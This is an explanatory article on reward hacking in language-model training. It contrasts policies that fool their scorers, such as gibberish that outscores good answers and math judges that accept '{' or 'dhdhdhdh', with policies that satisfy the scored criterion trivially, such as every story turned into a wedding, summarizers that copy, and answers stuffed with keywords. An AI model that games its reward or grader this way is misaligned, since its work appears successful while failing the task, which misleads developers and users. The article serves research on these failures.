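# Adversarial exploitation and degenerate satisfaction of a computed reward

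## What a computed reward is and the two ways to beat it

Developers often train a language model by scoring its outputs with a program and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more frequent. This score is a computed reward, meaning that a fixed classifier or formula produces it and no person judges the individual outputs. A model can raise its score in two ways without doing what its developers wanted. In adversarial exploitation, the output lacks the property that the program should detect, but the program mistakenly gives it a high score. In degenerate satisfaction, the output has the property, but in a trivial form that does not serve the developers' purpose.

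Rewards for positive sentiment have produced an example of each. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to continue passages from novels and rewarded it when a classifier rated the text positive. When they left out one safeguard, the model stopped writing coherent English. Their published samples begin "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" whatever the story was about. The average score corresponded to a 99.97% probability that the text was positive.

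The other example is an anecdote that the pseudonymous researcher janus heard from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, and retold in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). An OpenAI model, over-optimized for a positive-sentiment reward, steered every story it received towards a wedding party. The prose was readable and the transitions mostly made sense.

Suppose a reader sees both outputs and judges only whether each is cheerful. The reader will say the wedding is cheerful, but will say the nonsense isn't, or ask what it means. So the scoring program was wrong only about the nonsense. A more accurate sentiment classifier won't stop the weddings, because it will still correctly score them as happy.

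### How reward training works

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. In reinforcement learning terms, the policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. Training makes some outputs more likely and others less, so an output that once had a one-in-a-million chance can become what the model writes every time.

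The reference model is the model as it stood before reward training began. Ziegler and colleagues started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, and trained it further on a large collection of books so that its continuations of fiction would read like fiction. The resulting model was their reference model. Its probabilities define which text counts as ordinary, such as a line of dialogue after a character walks into a police station, and which does not, such as "easily easily easily".

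The scorer is the classifier or formula that computes the reward. For what they called the mock sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether an Amazon product review was positive or negative, using equal numbers of each. They then used it to score fiction. The policy received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and added 24 tokens, and the classifier scored the excerpt and the continuation together. Since the policy could not alter the excerpt, it could change the score only through the 24 tokens it added.

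The reward was the classifier's log odds that the text was positive, meaning the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to the probability of "negative". A score of 0 means even chances. A score of 8, roughly the average for the nonsense strings, means odds of about 3,000 to 1. Log odds have no ceiling, so a policy can keep increasing its reward long after the classifier has become practically certain. Going from 8 to 10, for example, adds two points of reward but raises the probability only from 99.97% to a little over 99.995%, a difference that no reader could notice in a story.

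Training then runs as a loop. The policy writes continuations for a batch of excerpts, the scorer rates them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make continuations that scored better than expected more probable and those that scored worse less probable. Ziegler and colleagues ran this loop for two million continuations. Only the scorer evaluates the text, so if it overrates some odd string and the policy writes that string, the algorithm reinforces it just as it would a good sentence.

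A reward model is a scorer with a harder job than the sentiment classifier's. It is trained on human preferences between outputs. In the main experiments of the same paper, people picked the best of four continuations, and a network learned to give higher scores to the ones they picked. Once fixed, a reward model computes rewards and can make mistakes like any other scorer. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models can score gibberish above meaningful answers, so the nonsense seen in 2019 was not peculiar to a small classifier.

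Ziegler and colleagues set up the mock task because they wanted a reward they knew exactly. They used the classifier in place of a human judge and asked how many of its judgments a reward model would need to learn from. The task is also useful for studying the two failures because it is clear what the classifier measures and what it leaves out.

### The safeguard

The nonsense run lacked the KL penalty, a safeguard that subtracts from the reward when the policy's output probabilities move away from the reference model's. A coefficient called beta sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is large for an output that the policy now writes far more often than the reference model would, and small for one that was already common. The policy therefore benefits from departing from ordinary text only when the extra reward exceeds the penalty.

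KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its unit is the nat when the calculation uses natural logarithms. If the policy always writes a continuation that the reference model would write once in a thousand tries, the divergence is about 7 nats.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. One is that it keeps the policy in the region where the scorer's judgments are valid. Another is that it partly defines the task. They asked their human judges about style alone and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A sentiment score doesn't measure whether the text continues the story sensibly, so that requirement came from the penalty's pull towards the reference model.

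With the penalty in place, the mock sentiment policy wrote ordinary English. In one sample, a group of characters at a police counter meets an officer with a friendly smile. Other samples sound like customer feedback. In a scene set beside two hearths, a character says, "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." The line is grammatical and positive, and the classifier probably scores such lines highly because it was trained on product reviews.

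An output is off-distribution when it is very improbable under the reference model and also unlike the data on which the scorer was trained or checked. A scorer cannot be relied on for such outputs. An output can meet one condition without the other. Fiction is ordinary for a model trained on books but rather different from Amazon reviews, so the mock sentiment classifier was scoring somewhat unfamiliar text from the first step. The nonsense strings meet both conditions. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10<sup>113</sup> different continuations of 24 tokens, and nearly all of them are strings that the reference model would not write and no customer would post.

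### Score, criterion and target

Three quantities are enough to describe what went wrong in each example. For a given prompt and output:

- r is the score the scorer gives.
- c is how far the output has the criterion, the property that the scorer is supposed to measure. In the mock task this is positive sentiment.
- u is how well the output meets the target, which is what the designer actually wants. Here that might be a good continuation of the story that is also cheerful.

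If all three sat on one scale, the amount by which the score flatters an output would split into two parts:

r − u = (r − c) + (c − u)

The first bracket is the scorer's error. The second is the shortfall of the criterion, the distance between having the property and being what the designer wanted. Adversarial exploitation gets its reward through the first bracket and degenerate satisfaction through the second. The split is an explanatory device that does not come from Ziegler and colleagues or the other works discussed here. It is only arithmetic, since c is added and then subtracted, but it is useful because it requires a separate judgment of c, which people tend to skip when they look at a bad output with a high score.

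Some invented figures, on a scale from 0 to 10, show the idea.

| Output | r | c | u | r − c | c − u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense string | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Story diverted to a wedding | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Good, fairly cheerful continuation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The nonsense gets a 1 for sentiment because a generous reader might find it slightly cheerful (one of the published strings contains the words "Love this ride"). Training on the reward favors either of the top two rows over the third. The total gap, 10 in one case and 8 in the other, doesn't show which failure has occurred.

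Because the two failures have different causes, fixing one does not fix the other. If the sentiment scorer were perfect, so that r equaled c on every possible string, the nonsense would lose its reward, but the wedding would drop by only one point and still beat the good continuation. If the developer instead trained a new classifier to detect good cheerful stories, the criterion would be closer to the target, and the wedding should score lower. But the new classifier would still make errors on strange strings, and this more complicated property may well be harder to learn than sentiment was.

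In practice, nobody should expect to compute the two brackets precisely, because log odds from a classifier, a reader's rating of cheerfulness and an editor's opinion of a story have no common unit. The terms can also cancel. A sad but excellent story has a negative shortfall because it is better than its sentiment suggests, so a scorer that overrates its cheerfulness may give it about the right score. A single output can have both failures at once. The split still allows a rough sorting of high-scoring outputs by whether each one really has the property.

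Even that depends on stating the criterion carefully. Ziegler and colleagues compared the policy trained on the Amazon classifier with one trained on 5,000 human comparisons, in which people had chosen the most positive and happy continuation. Human judges preferred the second policy's output in 77% of contexts, probably in part because the classifier measured something different from what the judges had in mind. If the criterion is "happy moods and events in a story", the classifier makes errors on ordinary prose, such as the line about loving the whole room. The classifier was right about that line if the criterion is "sounds like a satisfied customer", but then the criterion was a poor choice. The difference matters little here, since either diagnosis would lead the developer to label some fiction. It is generally safer to write down the criterion before training, as a question that a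 person could answer about an output, and not to revise it after seeing what the policy does.

The example also shows that a scorer can err on output that isn't gibberish. Adversarial exploitation typically happens off-distribution, where the scorer's errors are large and common, so the output often looks strange. But its defining feature is that the output lacks the property the scorer is meant to measure.

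When the reward is a formula, the criterion should be read as what the formula was meant to measure. BLEU, for instance, scores a translation by counting the word sequences it shares with a human translation, but it was meant to measure accuracy. A jumble of matching phrases that translates nothing therefore counts as a scorer's error. If the criterion were shared word sequences instead, r would equal c by definition, the scorer would never err, and every failure would count as a shortfall of the criterion. The distinction between the two kinds of failure would then be useless for formulas. Some formulas do compute exactly what they were meant to measure, such as one that rewards a text for its length because the designer wanted a long text. Such a formula cannot be fooled about length, and padding is degenerate satisfaction.

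### Earlier names for the two failures

Researchers have described both failures before, mostly under names that cover the two together. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) uses "reward hacking" for any case in which a system gets more reward than its designers intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. The paper divides reward hacking into reward gaming, where the system exploits a fault in the reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process itself, for example by altering the code or the stored reward. A policy that can only add 24 tokens to a story cannot interfere with that process, so its failures are cases of gaming. The paper mentions inputs crafted to fool the reward model as one source of gaming. It also uses the phrase "degenerate solutions" to a flawed objective, but applies it to exploited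 software bugs as well as to trivial successes.

Their paper says that better reward models can, in principle, solve reward gaming. That is reasonable on their assumptions, since they wanted a reward model to learn the user's intentions as a whole, and such a model would measure what the user wants. The claim does not hold for a sentiment classifier, which could measure sentiment perfectly and still reward text about weddings that the user didn't want.

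Specification gaming is the closest earlier term for degenerate satisfaction. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and illustrates it with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Whether the term covers only degenerate satisfaction depends on what one takes the literal specification to be. The wedding satisfies "write something positive" and the nonsense does not, but both satisfy "get a high number from this classifier". "Reward model hacking" is a closer match for adversarial exploitation. Some alignment researchers use it when a policy exploits a learned reward model's mistakes on off-distribution inputs.

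An older division, between specification and robustness problems, does not separate the two failures, because both are specification problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small test environments, each with a reward the system could see and a hidden performance function expressing what the designers really wanted. It called a problem one of specification if the two functions differed and one of robustness if they were identical. Here u corresponds to the hidden function, and r differs from u in both failures. The paper itself classes the exploitation of errors in a reward function as a specification problem. A fooled classifier is not robust, but the paper uses robustness to mean a quality of the system being trained, which may have to cope with an adversary in its surroundings. In adversarial exploitation, the policy is the adversary and the scorer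 is what fails to cope.

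## How a policy finds outputs that fool the scorer

A policy can act as an adversary without any plan to deceive. If it writes a few outputs that the scorer overrates, and these score higher than good work, training will make them more frequent.

### Why the highest score is often a mistake

Developers fit a classifier by adjusting its parameters until its predictions match a set of labeled examples. The fit gives some assurance about similar inputs, so the sentiment classifier should score most new product reviews sensibly. But it also returns a score for any string that looks nothing like a review. Those scores are extrapolated from the reviews it was fitted to, and nobody has checked them.

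When the scorer extrapolates, it scores some nonsense too high and some too low, so a developer who tries a few random strings may see nothing alarming. But a search for the maximum keeps the overrated strings and drops the underrated ones. The more strings it covers, the larger the error in the score of the string it selects.

Suppose, as a rough model, that the scores of nonsense strings are independent draws from a bell curve with a low average. The highest of a thousand scores would lie about 3 standard deviations above the average, and the highest among all 10<sup>113</sup> possible continuations of 24 tokens would lie about 23 above it. If a delightful sentence scored 10 standard deviations above the average, a thousand random checks would almost certainly find no nonsense string that scored as high, even though an astronomical number of them would score higher. Real scorers tend to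 give similar strings similar scores, so the draws aren't independent, and these figures only illustrate how badly a random check can mislead.

The result of such a search is easy to see with images. To find out what an image classifier has learned, researchers sometimes adjust an image's pixels step by step to maximize the classifier's "dog" score. The resulting image may look vaguely like a Dalmatian, but nobody would mistake it for a picture of a dog.

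Many functions fit the labels on the training photographs but differ on other images. One picked at random would probably give some bizarre image a higher dog score than any real dog. The network's design and the way it learns favor functions that work sensibly on new photographs. But a classifier is safe to maximize only if it ranks a real dog above every other possible image, which is much harder than classifying photographs correctly.

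Better scorers might meet the requirement, or come close enough that the outputs they score highest are at least decent. People can tell that the strange image is not a dog, so judgment can hold up this far from ordinary photographs. However, two leading reward models lack this ability.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang and colleagues attacked a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. They trained a second language model, the attack policy, by reinforcement learning, using only the reward model's scores. Before each output reached the reward model, a fixed substitution replaced every token with a different one, turning the policy's ordinary language into gibberish. Training then favored wording that the substitution turned into high-scoring gibberish.

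They tested two substitutions, A and B, on 100 prompts each, with eight responses per prompt. For comparison, they also scored strings of random tokens and answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Text scored | Mean score | Responses that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish from B, before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Gibberish from A, after training | +33.64 | 97.6% |
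| Gibberish from B, after training | +43.78 | 100% |

One prompt was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack's response repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat" among scraps of several languages, and it scored +43.75, against +30.63 for GPT-5's story. Nobody would prefer the gibberish, so this is adversarial exploitation. A second reward model, built on a different language model, also scored gibberish produced by training higher, with averages of +16.86 and +14.81 against +8.12 for GPT-5's answers.

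The table also shows that text doesn't score highly just because it is strange. Random tokens, which are about as strange as text can be, scored badly, and the substituted text scored even worse before training. Sampling more random strings would not have helped much, since the eight random strings for a prompt typically spanned less than 2 points. Large scoring errors are possible on off-distribution text, but it takes a search to find the ones that raise the reward.

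Some of those errors depend on the length of the output. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the gibberish from substitution A, its average score stayed below GPT-5's at every length they tried up to 1,792 tokens. The score was about +7 at that length, but rose above +30 when they restored the last 256 tokens. A developer who tests a reward model on only a few lines of gibberish could easily miss such an error.

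The experiment made the search easier than ordinary training would in two ways. It had no KL penalty, so the policy wasn't penalized for moving away from its usual text. The substitution also turned every response into gibberish before it reached the reward model, starting from the first step, whereas an ordinary language model hardly ever writes gibberish. The results therefore establish that such outputs exist and that a search guided only by scores can find them, but not how often a policy would find them without the substitution.

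### Runs that reached nonsense unaided

The unpenalized sentiment runs by Ziegler and colleagues are an early example. Their policy could write fluent fiction at the start, and its text reached the classifier unaltered, but it still ended up producing gibberish. In the published samples, it produced the same string both times for all three story openings.

They also tried an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the outputs varied, with a target of 30 nats, which is as much variety as an even choice among about ten trillion strings. The samples varied, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", but they were still gibberish, and the average score was again about +8.0. The classifier evidently misjudged a huge number of strings, which makes its mistake much easier to find than if it had misjudged only one.

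Satisfied customers use the words "easily", "instantly" and "love", and each one probably raised the classifier's log odds a little. Few real reviews contain "easily" three times in a row, so the training data gave little evidence of how much the third should add. The policy could therefore have built up the string one word at a time instead of finding it whole by luck. This is a guess from the samples, since the paper doesn't trace how the policy reached them.

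Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a later case involving a larger model on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. The policy was being trained on math problems, with a language model judging its solutions. The reward suddenly jumped to perfect because the judge was giving full marks to solutions that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Karpathy said this happened because the judge's training had included nothing like them. He gave no data, but if his recollection is right, this is a clear case of a policy fooling its scorer, because the solutions were wrong.

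In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a similar run, in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems. A rule-based program compared each answer with the answer key, and a small language model rechecked the answers that the program rejected. Fine-tuning the small model to judge answers had made it more accurate on a fixed test set. After about 450 training iterations, the reward surged. To find out whether the answers had improved, the researchers had GPT-4o grade samples from each checkpoint. Its grades did not rise with the reward, and they fell steeply towards the end of the run. Most of the outputs that the small model wrongly accepted contained no answer to compare with the key. They were either a single character, such as "{", or long stretches of meaningless text.

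Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, describes more cases of this sort. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct solution. Li and colleagues trained against a judge that gave only a pass or a fail, and 5 of their 10 runs on a set of math problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Neither kind of output is gibberish, but both lack correctness, the property being scored. A policy can also fool a scorer with fluent, complete answers, which are much harder to notice.

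The failure also occurs in agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, describes a trial in which its automatic checker supplied the training reward. On search tasks that required a single write action, the agent learned to fill that action with increasingly complex code. The code overwhelmed the language model that did part of the checking, causing it to pass work it should have failed.

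Strange text can come from training that has broken down, so it doesn't by itself establish that a policy has fooled its scorer. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reward training of a trillion-parameter model, reports that removing the KL penalty made the policy's entropy collapse, meaning that its outputs lost nearly all their variety. The reward eventually crashed too. A policy exploiting its scorer has a high reward, so the crash points to a breakdown in training.

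In degenerate satisfaction, a policy earns reward for strange text even though the scorer makes no mistake. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested rewards that need no outside judge, including one based on how concentrated the policy's next-token probabilities are. In one run, responses grew to about 8,100 tokens and their entropy fell almost to zero, while accuracy on the programming problems fell from 16.6% to 13.9%. The text was useless, but the scorer correctly measured how concentrated the policy's probabilities were.

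### What the policy can reach

Ordinary training finds outputs that fool the scorer in some runs but not others. Half of the runs by Li and colleagues did not collapse, although all the runs used the same judge. Much of the difference comes from exploration, meaning which outputs the policy happens to try.

With a pass-or-fail scorer, training maximizes the probability that the scorer accepts the output. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that this objective treats a wrong answer that the scorer accepts the same as a correct one. Their effects on training differ only in how often the policy writes each. The scorer rates only outputs that the policy samples, so a scorer error that the policy never triggers has no effect on training, however large it is.

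GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples a group of outputs for each prompt and measures how far each reward lies from the group's average, in standard deviations. If a problem is too hard for the policy and all eight outputs in a group fail, every reward equals the average and the policy doesn't change. But if one of the eight is a stray "{" that the scorer accepts, its reward lies about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and training strongly reinforces it. On an easier problem, where five of the other seven outputs are correct, the reward for the same "{" would lie only about 0.6 above. Training therefore reinforces a fooling output most strongly when correct outputs are rare. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern from an experiment in which the policy could overwrite the program that graded it.

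Some outputs are too rare for a policy to find by sampling alone. Over the two million continuations in a run by Ziegler and colleagues, an output with a one-in-a-million chance would have come up about twice if the policy's probabilities had stayed fixed, and one with a one-in-a-trillion chance almost certainly never. But when a slightly odd output scores slightly better, training makes similar outputs more likely, and still odder ones become likely enough to be sampled. A graded score such as log odds rewards each of these small steps. A pass-or-fail score rewards none of them until it wrongly accepts an output, which may be why so many exploits against pass-or-fail scorers are outputs a model could easily produce by accident, such as an empty one. Even long gibberish, which Huang and colleagues saw, can be easy to find this way, because the policy doesn't need to produce any particular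 string if the scorer accepts a tenth of all gibberish.

Egashira and colleagues tested the role of frequency by planting errors in the scorer for arithmetic tasks, so that it wrongly rewarded outputs with a certain trigger, such as a particular word. The harm grew with the product of how often the policy produced the trigger at the start and how much better outputs with the trigger scored than other outputs. When the trigger was "python", the share of problems solved on the first try fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", the share leveled off at 64.3%. The policy never exploited a trigger that worked only half the time, because it raised the reward too little.

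By comparison, errors that follow no pattern do little damage. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of their questions, and their policy still reached 72.0% on a math test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. A scorer's overall error rate is thus a poor guide to whether a policy will fool it. That depends on whether the errors share a feature the policy can learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi, who report both experiments, draw the same conclusion from their survey as a whole.

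Whether a policy finds a flaw also depends on how long it trains. In another experiment from the survey, researchers built eight biases into judges. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Karpathy said that training against a language model judge might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000, because the policy is almost guaranteed to find a flaw. He seems right that longer training raises the risk, but "almost guaranteed" is too strong for these results.

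Huang and colleagues found that a vulnerable scorer can go unexploited. Before fine-tuning their small judge, they had used the original version as the scorer in a run that showed no sign of exploitation. When they later tested both versions on wrong answers designed to fool them, the original accepted 23.6% of the near-empty answers, such as a lone "{", and 20.8% of the gibberish. The fine-tuned version, which a policy had exploited, accepted more of the near-empty answers (29.5%) but less of the gibberish (10.6%).

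They suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the original judge, but that is an odd explanation, since typing "{" takes no skill and a policy trained from the same base model did it against the other judge. It seems at least as likely that the policy seldom wrote such outputs during that run, or that they didn't earn high scores often enough when it did. Either way, a training run that finds no exploit is weak evidence that a scorer is sound, because a longer run or a policy that tends to write different outputs may find one. Testing this judge directly with deliberately bad answers exposed the weakness, and such answers can also be used to train a more robust judge. Ordinary training can sometimes find flaws that a deliberate attack misses, though. Gupta and Joshi mention a scorer that withstood attacks computed from its own gradients, which show how each change to the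 input would move the score, but that a policy beat in ordinary reward training.

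## How a policy earns the reward with trivial outputs

A policy can also earn a high reward for bad work even when the scorer makes no mistakes. This can happen whenever the criterion leaves out something the target requires. For example, a sentiment score doesn't depend on the plot, so a story that abandons its plot for a celebration won't score lower and may score higher.

Trivial outputs have an advantage over good ones, which must do more than earn the reward. A story about a burglary can be only so cheerful while still being about the burglary, and a summary that rephrases its source may get a fact wrong.

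Trivial outputs are also easy to find. The reference model learned from ordinary text, which contains weddings, quoted sentences and one-word answers, so it sometimes writes these before any reward training. The policy then only has to write them more often, whereas getting from fluent fiction to gibberish takes many small steps.

### How training amplifies a rare output

Suppose that one story in a thousand contains a wedding, that these stories score above average, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of a wedding by 1.5. After 17 rounds about half the stories contain a wedding, and after 34 rounds about 99.9% do. These figures are invented, and real growth tends to be slower at first, because training can reinforce an output only when the policy samples it. But a habit too rare for a developer to notice at the start can still spread to nearly all of a policy's outputs in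 a short time.

The KL penalty puts a limit on this growth. For a given reward and a given beta, there is a best possible policy, and Ziegler and colleagues used the formula for it in their sentiment task:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e<sup>r(x,y)/β</sup>

Here x is the prompt, y is an output, ρ is the reference model and π is the best policy. The formula multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If stories with weddings score 2 points more than other stories and beta is 0.2, the odds of a wedding rise by a factor of e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. If one story in a thousand has a wedding under the reference model, about 96% do under the best policy.

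The reward an output needs to become common therefore depends heavily on its starting probability. A modest advantage is enough for a trivial but ordinary output, whereas one that the reference model would practically never write needs an enormous reward.

### A wedding for every prompt

The anecdote about wedding parties that janus heard from Paul Christiano fits this account well, although it came without samples or measurements. In at least one case, instead of steering the story towards a wedding, the model ended it, wrote a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party. This is a cruder way to earn the same reward, but the text is still ordinary, since novels contain section breaks and a new section need not continue the previous scene.

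According to Christiano, the model was optimizing the sentiment of the text it added, and the classifier was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding was therefore the highest-scoring continuation however the story began. He also called the classifier a weak predictor of sentiment, so its errors may have played some part.

He contrasted this with a model rewarded for how well it meets a user's request. For that model, the best output changes with the prompt, because a good answer to one question is usually a bad answer to another. A sentiment reward hardly depends on the prompt. Once the policy finds that weddings earn a high reward, it can add one to a story that starts in a police station or with a shipwreck, and every batch of training stories reinforces the same habit.

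Repetition doesn't reduce the reward either, because this kind of scorer rates one output at a time and scores the thousandth wedding story as highly as the first. A person who read the stories separately might also rate each one as fairly cheerful, and would object only after seeing several in a row.

### Summarizers that copied

The best-documented case comes from the summarization experiments of Ziegler and colleagues. The reward came from a model that learned from 60,000 human judgments of which summary was best, rather than from a formula or a sentiment classifier. The researchers retrained this reward model 19 times during the run as people judged the policy's newer outputs. The mechanism is the same as with those simpler rewards, and the researchers measured it.

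The policy wrote summaries of up to 75 tokens for Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. After training, it copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on the Reddit posts and 98% of the time on the news. The researchers called the models "smart copiers".

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that open with the source's first three words, before reward training | 1.3% | 10.4% |
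| The same, after reward training | 28.3% | 77.6% |
| Accurate summaries, before reward training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries, after reward training | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Trained policy preferred to human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Trained policy preferred to the source's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |

People were instructed to choose a useful summary that accurately stated the important points, and to penalize summaries containing information that wasn't in the source. The instructions did not mention copying. A sentence copied whole from an article is usually still true, while the model's own wording was seldom accurate before training. The researchers' first explanation was that the original model sometimes copied and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced copying. If so, the reward model correctly gave the copies high scores for accuracy. But the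 researchers had hoped for a model that could also restate a text in its own words.

The table shows that the odds of a summary opening with the source's first three words rose about thirtyfold on both datasets. The close match is probably a coincidence, since the two runs used different values of beta. For the news articles, beta was 0.1, and the researchers had scaled the reward so that the original model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1. By the formula above, a thirtyfold rise needs a reward advantage of only 0.34. Training may have stopped short of the best possible policy, in which case the true advantage was larger, but a fairly mild preference for copying could have been enough to produce the rise.

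How often a model shows a habit before training doesn't determine how far the habit will spread. The researchers also applied the same kind of reward training to a model that had first learned from human-written summaries. Before the reward training, it opened with the source's first three words about as often as the original model did, in 1.5% of Reddit summaries and 9.4% of news summaries. Afterward, those rates had risen to only 7.9% and 16.6%. On the news, its own wording was already accurate in 19 of 30 cases, so copying could improve accuracy less. This doesn't fully explain the result, because its wording was accurate in only 8 of 30 cases on Reddit. People still preferred the policy that copied more, in 80% of comparisons on Reddit and 74% on the news, so more copying would probably have earned this model more reward too.

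Accuracy alone doesn't easily explain the wins over human-written summaries, and Ziegler and colleagues offer a second explanation. It is very easy to check whether a summary copies the source, so people who checked mainly for that could work quickly. Collecting judgments during training had made quality control harder, and the researchers failed to notice or penalize this shortcut. If this is right, the reward model learned what people chose, but their choices were a poor guide to what makes a good summary. Retraining the reward model on fresh judgments could not help much, because those judgments also favored copying.

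One comparison supports the second reading. People preferred the output of an untrained rule, which copies the first three sentences of the source, to human-written summaries in 97% of cases on Reddit and 89% on the news. They also preferred it to the trained policy's summaries, in 55% of cases on Reddit and 60% on the news. But they can't have looked only for copying, because the news policy copied whole sentences 98% of the time and should then have roughly tied with the rule. Perhaps they also noticed that news articles tend to put the important facts first.

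The policy kept some skill in choosing what to copy. When a Reddit post opened with a greeting or a filler word such as "hi" or "okay", the policy copied the opening only 0.2% of the time, compared with 28.3% for all posts. But this may not be a result of the reward, since the model never copied such openings before training.

### Constraints met by useless text

When a formula computes the reward, we can sometimes be certain that the scorer made no mistake. Users often attach constraints to a request, such as a minimum length or a word that the answer must include, and a short program can check many of them. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used such programs to compute a reward. They took requests from an existing collection, added up to six constraints to each, and rewarded the policy according to which constraints its answer satisfied.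 The reward did not depend on whether the answer addressed the request.

One prompt was a math problem that asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. The response had to contain at least 972 words, at least five uses of "interview", four other keywords including "shoulder" and "physical", and at least six highlighted passages. The policy repeated the five required words in bold, over and over, and never mentioned flowers or prices. This is degenerate satisfaction because the repetition really does supply the length, keywords and highlighting, even though the text looks as strange as the gibberish that fools a classifier.

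The reward training raised the score of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 25.5% to 44.6% on a test of unfamiliar constraints. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, which rates the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its score on a set of math word problems fell only slightly, from 84.3 to 83.2, so the model had kept its ability to solve them. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well answers dealt with the request, ignoring the constraints, and the model got higher ratings before the reward training than after.

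Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the same trade-off in five training setups, using models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the share of prompts whose constraints the answer met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while answer quality, rated from 1 to 10 by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in every setup. A language model's ratings can be wrong, but the published examples are clearly poor answers. One trained policy, asked to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points, wrote the four words with "!?!?" before each and defined none of them.

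Another prompt asked for an explanation of a piece of code, using no word more than five times. The trained policy answered only "config". Before training, the model had written a decent three-sentence explanation that already met the constraint. This example was not unusual. Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points among prompts where the answer passed both before and after training, and by 2.05 where training had turned a failure into a pass.

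A policy may give up a good answer that already earned full reward, probably because training works on averages over many samples. If full explanations meet such a limit 70% of the time and one-word answers always meet it, one-word answers earn more on average, even though many explanations earn just as much. The policy then learns to be brief in general, even where brevity isn't needed. The answer lengths fit this explanation. The smallest model's average fell from 485 tokens to 152. Quality fell most for constraints on individual words, where the models had performed worst before training and where answers also became much shorter.

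Large commercial models also sometimes meet a constraint with a trivial answer. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request that it answered very well without added constraints, earning an average rating of 9.33 from three judges. When they required the response to include exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the rating dropped to 2.00. Among the leading models they tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. This doesn't establish that rewarding models for meeting constraints caused the worse answers, because the models differ in many other ways.

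The OLMo 3 family allows a closer comparison because its public checkpoints include versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint met more constraints but answered the requests less well. The training between them also covered other tasks, so the constraint reward may not have caused the whole decline.

### Agreement without correctness

A policy can also earn the reward by giving the same answer every time. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on math problems without an answer key. For each problem, the policy wrote 32 solutions, and a program found the most common final answer. Solutions with that answer earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0. Rewarding the most common answer has some basis, since it is right more often than one drawn at random from the model's attempts.

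It worked well for a while. At its peak, training roughly doubled the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems that it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, the result was about as good as training with the correct answers. With the third, a collection of 17,398 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward suddenly rose. By 1,200 steps the policy was answering 1 to every problem. Asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage—" and then the answer 1. (There are eight.)

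Part of the collapse follows from how voting works. Suppose the policy answers a problem wrongly 55% of the time, always with the same wrong answer, and correctly 45% of the time. Among 32 solutions, the wrong answer will win the vote about 70% of the time if ties are split evenly, and the reward for each win makes that answer more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the policy's initially most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not it is correct. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes a method that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

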